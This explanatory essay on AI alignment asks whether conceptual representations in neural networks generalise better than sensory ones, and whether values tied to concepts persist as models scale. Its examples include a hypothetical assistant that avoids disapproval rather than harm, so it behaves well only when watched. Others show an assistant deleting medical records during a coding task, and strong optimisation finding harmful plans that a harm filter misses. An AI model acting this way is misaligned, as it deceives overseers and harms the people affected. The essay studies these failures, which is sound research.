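# Conceptual and sensory representations in neural networks: which generalise better, and what follows for alignment as models scale

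## The question and its terms

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. It forms internal representations, which are patterns of activity that encode something about the input. Sensory representations stay close to the raw material, encoding features such as an edge, a patch of texture or the spelling of a word. Conceptual representations correspond to things that people have concepts for, such as dogs, promises or harm. AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend, and several of its researchers argue that conceptual representations hold up better than sensory ones when conditions change. They conclude that values that training attaches to concepts should hold up too, even in systems far more capable than today's.

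That argument combines several separate claims, and different groups of researchers use some of its key words ("transfer", "concept", "shift") to mean different things. An example helps to distinguish them.

### One dog, three inputs

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the activity of units in the layer before it, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running an example through the network, measuring the error in the output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but not what the layers encode.

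*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, processes a photo of a dog. Early layers detect edges and then curves. Each curve detector responds to a curved boundary at one particular angle and stops responding as the image rotates. Later layers combine this activity into detectors for eyes, fur and snouts. Two mirrored sets of units then detect dog heads, one set for heads facing left and the other for heads facing right, and each set suppresses the other. Finally, the two pathways merge in units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

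A line drawing of the same dog has the outline but not the colour or fur, so the early layers have much less to detect. At this level, the printed word "dog" has almost nothing in common with the photo except strokes.

Whether some later part of the network responds alike to all three inputs depends on the network. InceptionV1 learned from labelled photos, so there is little reason to expect its dog-head units to respond to the letters "dog". CLIP, an image system built by OpenAI, learned from pictures paired with text. OpenAI found a unit in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

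Language models read and write text, so they can also process a drawing if it is written as code. *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary notes from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an "eye" feature in a language model. The feature responds to the eyes in a face typed out of keyboard characters, the eyes in a face drawn in code, and sentences about eyes in several languages.

### A scale, with no line across it

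A sensory representation varies with surface features of the input, such as texture, colour or exact wording. A conceptual representation stays much the same for one kind of thing, even when those features change. Most of what a network encodes lies somewhere between these extremes. A detector for left-facing dog heads ignores breed, lighting and background but still depends on pose. A detector that merges left-facing and right-facing heads ignores pose too, but this doesn't show it would respond to a sketch of a dog.

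So a representation's place on the scale depends on which surfaces researchers have tried. They can strip the surface away in steps. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* uses 24 items, each shown as a photo, a realistic line drawing and a cartoon made only of segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. A representation could easily generalise from the photos to the line drawings but not to the cartoons.

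Even the features that look most conceptual depend partly on form. Anthropic studied a drawing of a dog written as code and found that the features for body parts mostly still responded after changes to colour and size, but the order of the lines of code mattered. In one dog that a person had drawn, the line for the nose came before the lines for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose line after the eye lines.

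A further difficulty is distinguishing what Olah and colleagues call "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector". Both respond to the same ordinary photos. They respond differently only to unusual inputs, such as a dog without fur texture or fur texture without a dog.

A layer's depth is only a rough guide to its position on the scale from sensory to conceptual. In an image classifier, later layers tend to be more conceptual. In a language model, the last layers must instead produce the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" that carries the most abstract content, and a late "motor" band tied to the coming output. That division rests largely on one measuring technique, and in some models the boundaries are gradual. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*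 (2024) also reports that different languages and input types share representations in the intermediate layers.

A representation near the conceptual end does not guarantee good behaviour either. CLIP has a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. OpenAI got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this unit, which was possible because the unit responds to the same concept in different surface forms.

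### Finding out what a network encodes

Concepts do not reliably correspond to single units. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. OpenAI found no "San Francisco" unit in CLIP, although CLIP can often recognise that a photo was taken there. Researchers therefore often fit a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a network's internal activity whether some property is present.

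*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes one such method. A researcher collects pictures with and without basketballs, records a layer's activity for each picture, and fits a straight boundary between the two groups. The direction at right angles to that boundary stands for "basketball", and the researcher can shift the activity along it to test whether the concept affects the network's answers. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for "orange" instead.

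Freiesleben also sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A probe on its own tests only the first condition. A network can encode a property without using it. This difference matters a great deal for a question about values, so it is better to treat encoding and use as separate claims.

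### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Three kinds matter here, and a little notation keeps them distinct. Let *c* stand for the concepts present in a situation, *s* for the surface in which they appear, and *y* for the right answer. If the right answer depends on the concepts alone, then

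p(c, s, y) = p(c) · p(s | c) · p(y | c)

and each factor can change while the other two stay put.

A change in p(s | c) is a shift in surface, as when a network trained on photos of dogs receives sketches of them. A change in p(c) is a shift in which concepts occur, as when a network trained mostly on dogs and cats is deployed in a forest full of wolves. A change in p(y | c) is a shift in the right answer for a given concept. For example, the owner of a door camera trained to open the door for dogs may later decide that dogs must stay outside. The dogs look the same and come as often as before, but the correct output is now to keep the door closed.

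The standard vocabulary divides shifts differently, because it describes the raw input *x* and has no separate symbols for concept and surface. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions. In covariate shift the inputs change and p(y | x) stays fixed. In prior probability shift the frequency of each answer changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In concept shift p(y | x) itself changes, so despite its name the term describes the relation between input and answer. The sketches and the wolves can both count as covariate shift, since both change the inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds sub-population shift, in which the groups that make up the data stay the same but their proportions change. This is closer to a change in what concepts occur.

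No learning method can be robust to every change of that last sort, because such changes come from outside the learning procedure (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). Under the new rule, a door camera with a perfectly stable concept of "dog" would only give the wrong answer more consistently. A more abstract concept sometimes avoids this problem. "What the owner wants", for example, gives the right answer both before and after the new rule. This is part of the appeal of basing values on abstract concepts, but it helps only if the system's behaviour already depended on the owner's wishes.

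### Two meanings of "transfer"

People who ask whether low-level or high-level representations "transfer" better are often asking different questions. One is about feature reuse, or whether a representation learned for one task helps in learning another. The usual way to test this is to copy a trained network, freeze some of its layers and fine-tune the rest (continue training them on new data). Edge detectors do well by this standard because almost any image task involves edges, while few involve more specific features such as dog heads.

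The other question, readout stability, is whether a rule fitted to a representation before a shift still works afterwards, when the task stays the same and nothing is retrained. One such rule is "if this pattern is active, answer *dog*". Edge detectors can be excellent for reuse but have poor readout stability, because a rule that identifies dogs directly from the edges in photos is unlikely to work on a cartoon.

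Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, describe two situations. Keeping low-level features and learning new high-level ones suits a new task with little data, while keeping high-level features and relearning the low-level ones can suit the same task on slightly different data. Much of the dispute over which representations generalise better comes from confusing these two situations. An experiment showing that early layers are the most reusable is not evidence for or against the claim that later layers give the steadier readout.

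Readout stability also requires more than similar representations. *From photos to sketches* (Singer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2022) starts from the puzzle that networks trained on photos classify drawings poorly, even though other work had found that such networks represent drawings and photos in very similar ways. These findings can both be true if all the drawings land in a different region of the network's activity space from the photos but keep the same distances from one another. A boundary fitted to the photos would then be in the wrong place for the drawings, even though the structure is preserved.

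### The four links

The hopeful argument is about learned values. Here, a learned value is a lasting tendency, produced by training, to favour some outcomes or actions over others. The term implies nothing about feelings. Developers of language models usually train a network to predict text, then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the network's outputs receive scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to score outputs, typically using human judgements.

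For an assistant whose developers want it not to harm people, the hopeful argument requires four conditions, each of which can fail while the other three hold. The assistant's representation of harm must survive the shift (stability). Its behaviour must depend on that representation (use). Training must have tied the value to harm itself, not to something that occurred alongside harm in the training data (attachment). That tie must last as models get larger and through further training and strong optimisation (persistence).

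Stability fails if the assistant's harm representation, learned from examples of injuries and insults, doesn't respond to a change to a hospital's software that will delay people's treatment. The assistant still avoids whatever the representation picks out, as its developers hoped.

An assistant can have a good concept of harm and still fail to use it. The concept might guide its replies in conversation, where training exercised it, and there the value attaches to the right thing. During a long programming job, however, the assistant might choose its actions through routines that never use the concept. A probe would still find "harm" encoded in the network at the step where the assistant deletes somebody's medical records.

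A failure of attachment is harder to spot. Human judges marked down harmful answers during training, so harm and likely disapproval nearly always occurred together, and the assistant may have learned to avoid disapproval rather than harm. It would still use its concept of harm to predict what judges will dislike, so its behaviour would look right until it could do harm that no judge would notice.

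Persistence can fail even when everything else has gone well. Fine-tuning the assistant to finish jobs faster can weaken the tie between harm and avoidance as a side effect. The tie can also weaken under optimisation pressure, which is how hard a search or training process pushes for a high score on some measure. A harm representation that sorts ten ordinary plans correctly may not be safe as a filter on ten million. Among them is a plan that does great damage but barely registers as harmful, and a search for the most effective plan that passes the filter may well find it.

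### The test for anchoring

A learned value is anchored to a concept if behaviour follows that concept rather than a correlated proxy when the two differ. Experiments can test this by separating the concept from its proxy and observing which one the behaviour follows.

The simplest example comes from image classification. Freiesleben describes a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Snow was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not after the data shifts. If the backgrounds were swapped, a classifier that tracked the snow would reverse its answers, while one that tracked the animal would keep them. Testing on any number of photos like the originals would not have revealed this difference.

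For the assistant, one candidate proxy for harm is violent language. If the assistant refuses a request to "kill" a frozen program but helps with a politely worded request to get an elderly relative to sign away her house, its behaviour follows the wording rather than the harm. Disapproval is harder to separate from harm, because the experimenter has to create a situation in which harm would go unseen and the assistant's behaviour reflects that.

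The test rules out only the proxies that somebody thought to separate from the concept, so another feature that always accompanied the concept could still explain the behaviour. Results can also be mixed, with behaviour following the concept in most cases and the proxy in some, so anchoring comes in degrees. A failed test does not show which link broke. The assistant that helps with the house may have no stable representation of this sort of harm, or it may have one that plays no part in the decision. Running a probe, fitted beforehand on other examples, on the same cases helps to narrow this down. If the probe still detects harm in the polite request, the fault probably lies in use or attachment.

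## Theoretical reasons for concepts to be shared and stable

An AI system might share people's concept of harm in familiar cases but not in unfamiliar ones. The hopeful argument therefore needs reasons to expect both that a network will form the same concepts as people and that those concepts will keep working after a distribution shift. Most of the theory addresses sharing, starting either from compression or from the structure of the physical world. A separate argument from causation addresses stability, though it has less to do with concepts than it first appears.

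### Compression

An apple contains on the order of 10²⁵ atoms, but anyone who wants to predict where a thrown apple will land needs only a handful of numbers, such as its position, velocity and mass. The compression argument generalises from cases like this:

1. A few variables carry nearly all the information about an object that matters for most predictions.
2. A learner with limited memory and limited data predicts better if it stores those variables than if it stores every appearance of the object separately.
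3. There are few good ways to choose the variables.
4. Good predictors will therefore settle on the same ones, and these will be conceptual, because one small set of variables covers many different surfaces.

In arithmetic, for example, a learner that has worked out that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need to learn the sum separately for apples, sheep and coins.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, at least for physical objects. The claim that there are few good choices is weaker. The learner's purpose doesn't affect a lossless compression, but reducing an apple to a handful of numbers loses almost everything, and the purpose determines what is safe to lose. A greengrocer needs to know how ripe the apple is, but ripeness barely matters for predicting how it moves when thrown. People also compress the same ocean in different ways. Traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage by imagining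 how a reference island, sometimes one that doesn't exist, moves against the stars. Western anthropologists, used to bird's-eye maps, had great trouble working out what the island was for.

A short description can also be the wrong one. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that misleading cues are often easier to detect than the object itself, so a training process that favours simple solutions may favour the cue. For example, a network may identify a cow by the large patch of green around it. In an extreme numerical example they construct, predicting the answer from its cause takes weights of about a million, while predicting it from one of its side effects takes weights of about a millionth. A learner that favours small weights will use the side effect, which stops predicting the answer when conditions change. Compression therefore pushes learners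 towards few variables, but not necessarily the ones people have in mind.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would repair the weak premise by making the choice of variables depend mainly on the world. It combines three claims. First, the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of learners will form and use approximately the same summaries. The third claim is about internal structure, so two systems that gave identical answers by different internal means would count against it.

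The physical reasoning behind the hypothesis is clearest for a gas in a sealed box. Molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions grows until an observer knows nothing about individual molecules. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain predictable, because they are conserved. Anything outside the box can therefore respond only to these quantities, whatever its interests. Similarly, electrical engineers describe a resistor by a single number and ignore the motion of its atoms, because noise wipes out the effect of that motion on the rest of the circuit.

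If the hypothesis holds for concepts such as "person" and "tree", alignment becomes much easier. People care about such things rather than about arrangements of particles, and developers could expect an AI system to represent the same things. The hypothesis is more plausible for the things people value than for the values themselves, which vary more between cultures.

Purposes still matter to a limited extent under this hypothesis. A tribe on an equatorial island will have no concept of snow, and a learner indifferent to trees may never form a concept of them. The hypothesis requires the available concepts to be distinct, with no other concept very close to "tree". One piece of evidence is that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among a vast number of nearly identical meanings.

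The evidence against shared and stable concepts is that many good compressions differ only slightly from one another. A program that must reduce a photo to 100 colours will choose a slightly different palette for a slightly different photo. Defenders can reply that the differences stay small, which is good enough for most purposes. That reply is less reassuring when a powerful search is looking for the cases where two nearly identical concepts give different answers.

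### A theorem about shared variables

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) contains the most developed mathematical result in this area. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, an unobserved variable in the agent's model. Alice and Bob may use entirely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers.

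The answer involves two conditions on Alice's latent, Λ. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ after someone has seen one of the parts. In the exact case, ε is zero. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once an observer knows the temperature, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other.

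Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy. The "if" part holds because whatever X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, including everything needed to compute Alice's. The "only if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each mediate between X₁ and X₂, so Bob might use either as his latent. Alice's latent then has to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

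The theorem allows for small errors. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, both batches give the same answer, and the average uncertainty about one batch's answer, given the other batch, is about 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the answer, on average.

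This supports the hopeful argument less than it might seem to, because if Bob may use X₁ as his latent, he can satisfy the theorem by storing only the raw pixels of a photo. The pixels determine whether the photo shows a dog, but storing them doesn't give Bob a concept of a dog. To get from "computable" to "represented", Wentworth and Lorell rely on the intuition that a learner with a narrow internal channel should tend to send the natural latent through it, because the natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates. This is the compression argument with an added proof that the best choice is unique wherever a natural latent exists.

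Natural latents don't always exist, and everyday concepts often meet the conditions only loosely. Suppose the two parts are a dog's skull and its bark. Either one reveals that the animal is a dog, so redundancy holds. Mediation fails because small dogs have small skulls and high barks, so the skull still gives information about the bark even once we know the animal is a dog. A weaker result still covers this case. If each part alone reveals the same fact, then any latent that fully explains the connection between the parts also determines that fact.

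Harm is more difficult. In the earlier hospital example, nobody could infer the delay in treatment from the changed software alone or from the patients' condition alone, because the harm depends on how the two interact. The hospital's records and the families' complaints would each reveal the harm afterwards, but the assistant has to judge the change beforehand.

The theorem also concerns a single distribution, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. For example, if somebody heats one end of the gas container, the chunks no longer have a common temperature, so the variable that Alice and Bob shared no longer summarises the gas.

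### Natural or merely convergent

A rival account from May 2026, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, accepts that learners often arrive at the same concepts but attributes this to what the learners have in common. It draws an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. The similarity also depended on the backbone they already shared, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Likewise, learners should converge on a concept when they have similar data, tasks and limitations, and a change in any of these could stop them converging.

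How much two learners' concepts agree should then depend on how much the learners have in common. Aliens who live under the same physics would probably have arithmetic and some notion of a solid object. If they were also roughly our size, they would probably have concepts like "container" and "tool". To acquire the concepts of apples, money and promises, they might have to study Earth or learn from human data.

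Agreement between image classifiers and people can be shallow. A standard classifier labels ordinary photos of apples as a person would, but a change to the pixels that is barely noticeable to a person can make it label an apple as a toaster. Classifiers that process an image at several resolutions at once make mistakes that people find easier to understand, which suggests the mismatch depends partly on the network's design.

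Which of the two hypotheses is true matters most for the concept of goodness. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, acquired a fairly general concept of good through training. If that concept is natural, a capable learner trained on human data will tend to find it, and it should remain reliable when later systems depend on it heavily. If the concept is only convergent, the model and its developers could agree about almost every ordinary case and still disagree once a strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest on "good". More reinforcement learning could then damage the concept, even in a model that behaves well.

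Evolutionary psychology gives some reason to suspect that goodness is a convergent concept. Human moral instincts seem to be adaptations to life in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and intelligent creatures that lived like ants might have little use for our idea of fairness. But instincts are different from concepts. People are neither completely selfish nor completely selfless, yet they have concepts of both. A network could likewise form the human concept of good without human instincts.

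Critics of the new hypothesis object that it is hard to tell apart from the old one. Wings evolved more than once because physics allows few ways to fly, so the resemblance between wings seems inseparable from the laws of flight. The objection is fair given existing evidence, because models with similar designs and data would agree under either hypothesis. The predictions differ for learners with unfamiliar senses, architectures or goals, and for concepts under strong optimisation pressure. The hypotheses also differ formally, because the conditions for a natural latent refer only to the observables, not to any learner. A concept could therefore fail those conditions even if every existing model shared it.

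### Human data and human instruments

A more mundane explanation for shared concepts is that today's models learn from things people made. Photographs mostly show objects of human size, from angles and in places that photographers chose. Text describes the world in categories that people already had. Other kinds of data add variety, but people shape them too. Engineers chose the resolution of satellite images, and medical scans come with doctors' diagnoses. When two models trained on such data agree, it may be because both have learned how people record the world, rather than how the world itself is structured.

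The world may not have one set of concepts to find, either. Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass agree closely at everyday speeds, but in Einstein's theory, unlike Newton's, the masses of the parts generally don't add up exactly to the mass of the whole. A learner with data from every physical scale might end up with a patchwork of concepts that each work within their own range. Some of the best theoretical reasons for networks to agree also concern sensory features rather than concepts. Edge detectors are close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of a natural image, so different networks can be expected to form them. No comparable derivation exists for a concept like "dog", let alone an abstract one like "promise". Measuring how similar different models' representations are cannot settle whether there is one set of concepts while all the models learn from overlapping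 human data.

This only partly weakens the hopeful argument. The values in question are human ones, so human writing is a sensible source for a system's concept of harm, and the concept doesn't have to be part of the structure of the universe. A problem arises if the source changes, for instance if a growing share of training consists of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where human descriptions play a smaller role. The physical world would keep correcting the system's concept of a solid object during such training, but it is less clear what would keep correcting its concept of harm.

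### Why causes keep predicting

Sharing a concept with people doesn't by itself make a rule based on that concept reliable after a shift. The causal argument for reliability is that if a feature causes or defines the right answer, its relation to the answer stays the same in every setting that leaves the causal process intact. A feature that merely accompanies the answer, or results from it, keeps its relation to the answer only as long as the surrounding conditions last. A rule based on causes should therefore have readout stability. This conclusion applies to *conceptual* representations only if we also assume that they encode causes and that sensory representations encode things that accompany those causes.

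Arjovsky and colleagues turn the causal part into a training method called invariant risk minimisation. They assume that the training data comes from several environments, such as different countries or cameras. Let X be the input, Y the answer and Φ(X) the network's representation of the input. The representation is invariant if, for any two environments *e* and *e′* and any value *h* that occurs in both,

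E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

This equation expresses readout stability, which means that the correct answer for a given internal pattern is the same on average everywhere. The theory allows many kinds of shift, but not one that changes the average answer given the answer's direct causes. The door-camera owner who decides that dogs must stay outside makes such a change.

Their test case, Colored MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a rule based on the digit's shape is right 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green to indicate its label. The colour is wrong for 20% of digits in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

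A rule that follows colour is therefore right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average if the two are the same size. In the test it is right 10% of the time. The shape rule scores 75% throughout. A network that simply minimises its training errors has good reason to prefer colour. When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is right in

(0.85 × 0.25) / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 65%

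of cases. In the test environment the same calculation, with 0.10 and 0.90 in place of 0.85 and 0.15, gives about 4%.

| Rule or network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network with invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Network that sees only grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

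The ordinary network's 87.4% is higher than any rule based on shape and colour could reach on fresh images, so it presumably memorised some of the training examples. The invariant method reaches most of the accuracy of a network without access to colour. It uses the fact that colour's reliability varied between the two training environments while shape's did not. Pooling and shuffling the data, as developers commonly do, discards this information.

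However, the practical version of this method can do worse than ordinary training. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduce the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and change how often each is right. Shape is now right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When colour becomes wrong 90% of the time, the loss (half the average squared error) is 0.18 for the ideal invariant rule, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version of the invariant method. The practical version checks only whether rescaling the network's output would reduce the loss in any training environment, and a rule that still relies on colour can pass that check.

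### Invariance is not abstractness

The calculated results for Colored MNIST depend on which feature has a stable relation to the label, not on which is more abstract. If the label had followed colour 75% of the time in every environment and its relation to shape had varied, the numbers would be the same with the two rules swapped, and the network that ignored shape would be the robust one.

A high-level concept can easily be a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues start by imagining a network whose training photos of cows mostly show green pasture. The network learns to recognise cows by the colour of the landscape, much as the husky classifier learned to rely on snow. A more sophisticated network might form a concept of pasture that covers summer and winter, photos and paintings, and still use it to identify cows. That concept could hold up under every change in surface appearance, but the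 network would still misclassify a cow on a beach.

Sensory features can also be the more reliable ones. A program that checks passwords must respond to the exact characters, and if it represented "dog" and "hound" alike, it would accept wrong passwords. The surface form defines the right answer in this task, so the sensory feature stays reliable under any shift that leaves the password unchanged.

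Conceptual representations therefore have an advantage on tasks where a concept defines the right answer, which includes many of the tasks people care about. The model also has to learn the right concept, and whether it does depends on where the labels come from. When human annotators label photos, what they see in the photos causes the labels. Likewise, what human judges notice in an assistant's replies causes their harm scores, so even a perfectly invariant predictor would predict the judges' disapproval, which can differ from actual harm, as discussed earlier.

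### What a robust agent must have learned

The causal argument so far shows that causal knowledge helps an agent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that under certain conditions an agent needs it. Their agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy. A shift in the environment then fixes a variable at one value, moves it by a set amount or flips it, or does one of these with some probability.

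Suppose the agent's regret stays below a bound δ under all such shifts, without retraining. Then, by the theorem, for almost all tasks of this kind, an outsider could reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences utility from the agent's decisions alone. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and are zero for a perfect agent.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. As a simplified example, suppose treatment A is better than treatment B by 3 units under one shift and worse by 1 unit under another. If the first shift happens with probability *q* and the second otherwise, the best choice switches when 3*q* = 1 − *q*, or *q* = 1/4. An outsider who sees the agent switch there learns the ratio between the two effects. Enough of these switching points reveal the whole causal model.

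The conditions are demanding:

- The agent must cope with shifts in every variable of the environment, including ones it never observes.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment, which excludes most long-running tasks.
- The agent knows which shift has happened. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge.

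Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction on the agent's decision could be dropped, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. The requirement that the agent be robust to so many shifts is harder to relax. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have learned only part of the causal model, and no real system has shown robustness to all of them.

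The theorem applies to agents that are already robust, so it doesn't show that ordinary training will produce robust agents. Even an unlimited number of training examples from a single pool generally won't reveal which variables are causes and which are effects. The learner also needs experiments, further assumptions or data from several environments. The agent's decisions contain the same information as the causal model, but the theorem doesn't require the network to store that information in a form that a probe could find.

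Still, this is the strongest theoretical support for the stability link, because it applies regardless of architecture or training method. If future systems act competently under a wide range of changes, they must have learned how the relevant parts of the world work, which could include how a software change affects patients. But this knowledge doesn't determine what they will use it for. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* utility that depends on the variables in the model. A doctor who adapts well to a new ward needs to know how its drugs affect the patients, but someone could use the same knowledge to poison them.

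## Theoretical arguments about values that rest on concepts

The theorems about causal models concern what an AI system knows. There is a separate dispute about whether a value becomes attached to that knowledge (the attachment link) and whether it stays attached as the system grows more capable (the persistence link). The people in this dispute have few proofs and argue mostly from comparisons with brains and evolution. Such comparisons can show that an outcome is possible, or how it might fail, but not how often it will happen in trained networks.

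### Values as concepts learned from language

The most detailed hopeful case, from 2023, begins with an openly speculative account of how people come to have values. In this account, much of the brain's cortex learns by predicting what the person will see, hear or read next, and so builds a world model, which represents what exists and what leads to what. Older circuits learn from rewards such as food, by strengthening whatever behaviour came before the reward. People in rich countries seldom go hungry, so these rewards leave many of their decisions open. They then decide by asking what they *should* do, and answer using concepts such as fairness and loyalty that they learned from the people around them. Human values would then be mainly concepts in a world model built largely from language, and only loosely connected to innate drives.

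The account explains why a conversation can change someone's values and why people act against values they sincerely profess. It also suggests why values might attach to moral concepts easily. People talk about right and wrong constantly, so these concepts become prominent in their world models. Once a person's reward system treats "good" as rewarding, closely related concepts become somewhat rewarding too.

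A language model trained on human writing learns from the same source, so it should form similar concepts, and later training would only have to make it pursue them. The most confident claim in the 2023 case is that the concepts will be there and will improve as models grow. The least certain is that reinforcement learning makes a model pursue them, and whether they would survive strong optimisation is left as a further unsolved problem.

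Appeal can also spread between neighbouring concepts when it shouldn't. If people hear two ideas mentioned together often enough, their approval of one extends to the other, even if the ideas have no logical connection, which is how the account explains propaganda. One piece of evidence offered for the account is that in 2023 ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. OpenAI's human raters had probably never scored songs about either man, so their feedback had presumably spread through some broader political concept. This is a guess, because the training data isn't public. If it is right, values do spread through concepts, and can do so in ways nobody intended.

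Values themselves may not be shared concepts. For example, two cultures can share a concept of liberty but disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. An AI system could learn the concept from either culture's books, but it would learn different values from each. Wentworth once gave a personal estimate of about 70% that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, and later raised it to at least 85%. He gave no figure for whether values themselves are shared concepts, and called that question more uncertain.

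### Whether judging is easier than achieving

A follow-up argument from 2024 gives five reasons to think that the ability to judge outcomes generalises further than the ability to bring them about. If so, an AI system's values should keep up with its growing abilities.

One argument is that language models already encode much of what human judges care about. Developers often make a reward model by adding only a single layer or a small network on top of an existing language model, which is good evidence for this claim. But the addition depends on whatever the language model represents, so its small size is little evidence of how well the reward model will handle unfamiliar cases.

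A judge can also treat any doubtful outcome as bad and usually lose little, whereas somebody trying to achieve something in the world has to explore. However, this caution works only if the system notices that an outcome is doubtful, and it might not notice in the hospital example, because the change to the software looks like ordinary engineering.

The argument also draws on mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but to check whether a plan harms anyone, a judge must predict what the plan will do, which takes much of the same knowledge as making the plan.

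The remaining reasons come from human life. Many societies accepted slavery, which makes it hard to believe the claim that people's problems come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it, and very rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Young children do know what they want long before they can get it, but a child who wants the whole cake is judging by its own values. Teaching it to want to share, as its parents would like, takes longer.

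Further evidence for the argument was how poorly AI agents handled long tasks in 2024, but agents have improved a great deal since then, so this evidence is now weaker. An important concession in the argument is that reward models have errors that another network can find if developers train it directly against the scores without restraint, especially if that network is more powerful than the reward model, as it usually is. The harm filter that screens ten million plans has the same weakness.

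### Knowing a value and acting on it

All five reasons are mainly about knowing what people value. A simple model of choice shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a system picks the action *a* with the highest total

Σₒ P(o | a) · V(o)

where *o* ranges over possible outcomes, P is what the system predicts, and V is how strongly it favours each outcome. Real networks needn't compute anything like this, but the formula keeps two things apart. What the system knows about human values belongs to P, along with its knowledge of chemistry and traffic. The hopeful argument needs V to match human values as well.

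Suppose the hospital assistant gains 5 units by finishing its job early, and the quickest method would harm patients. Compare two assistants that predict this harm equally well. The first counts the harm as −100, so its total is −95 and it rejects the method. The second counts people's *disapproval* as −100. If people are certain to find out, its total is also −95 and it rejects the method, so the two assistants behave identically when they are watched. If there is only a 1% chance that people will find out, the second assistant's expected total is 5 − 1 = 4, and it uses the method.

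Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so generalise differently. Developers also cannot check every situation directly, so *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls for models that behave well "for the right reasons".

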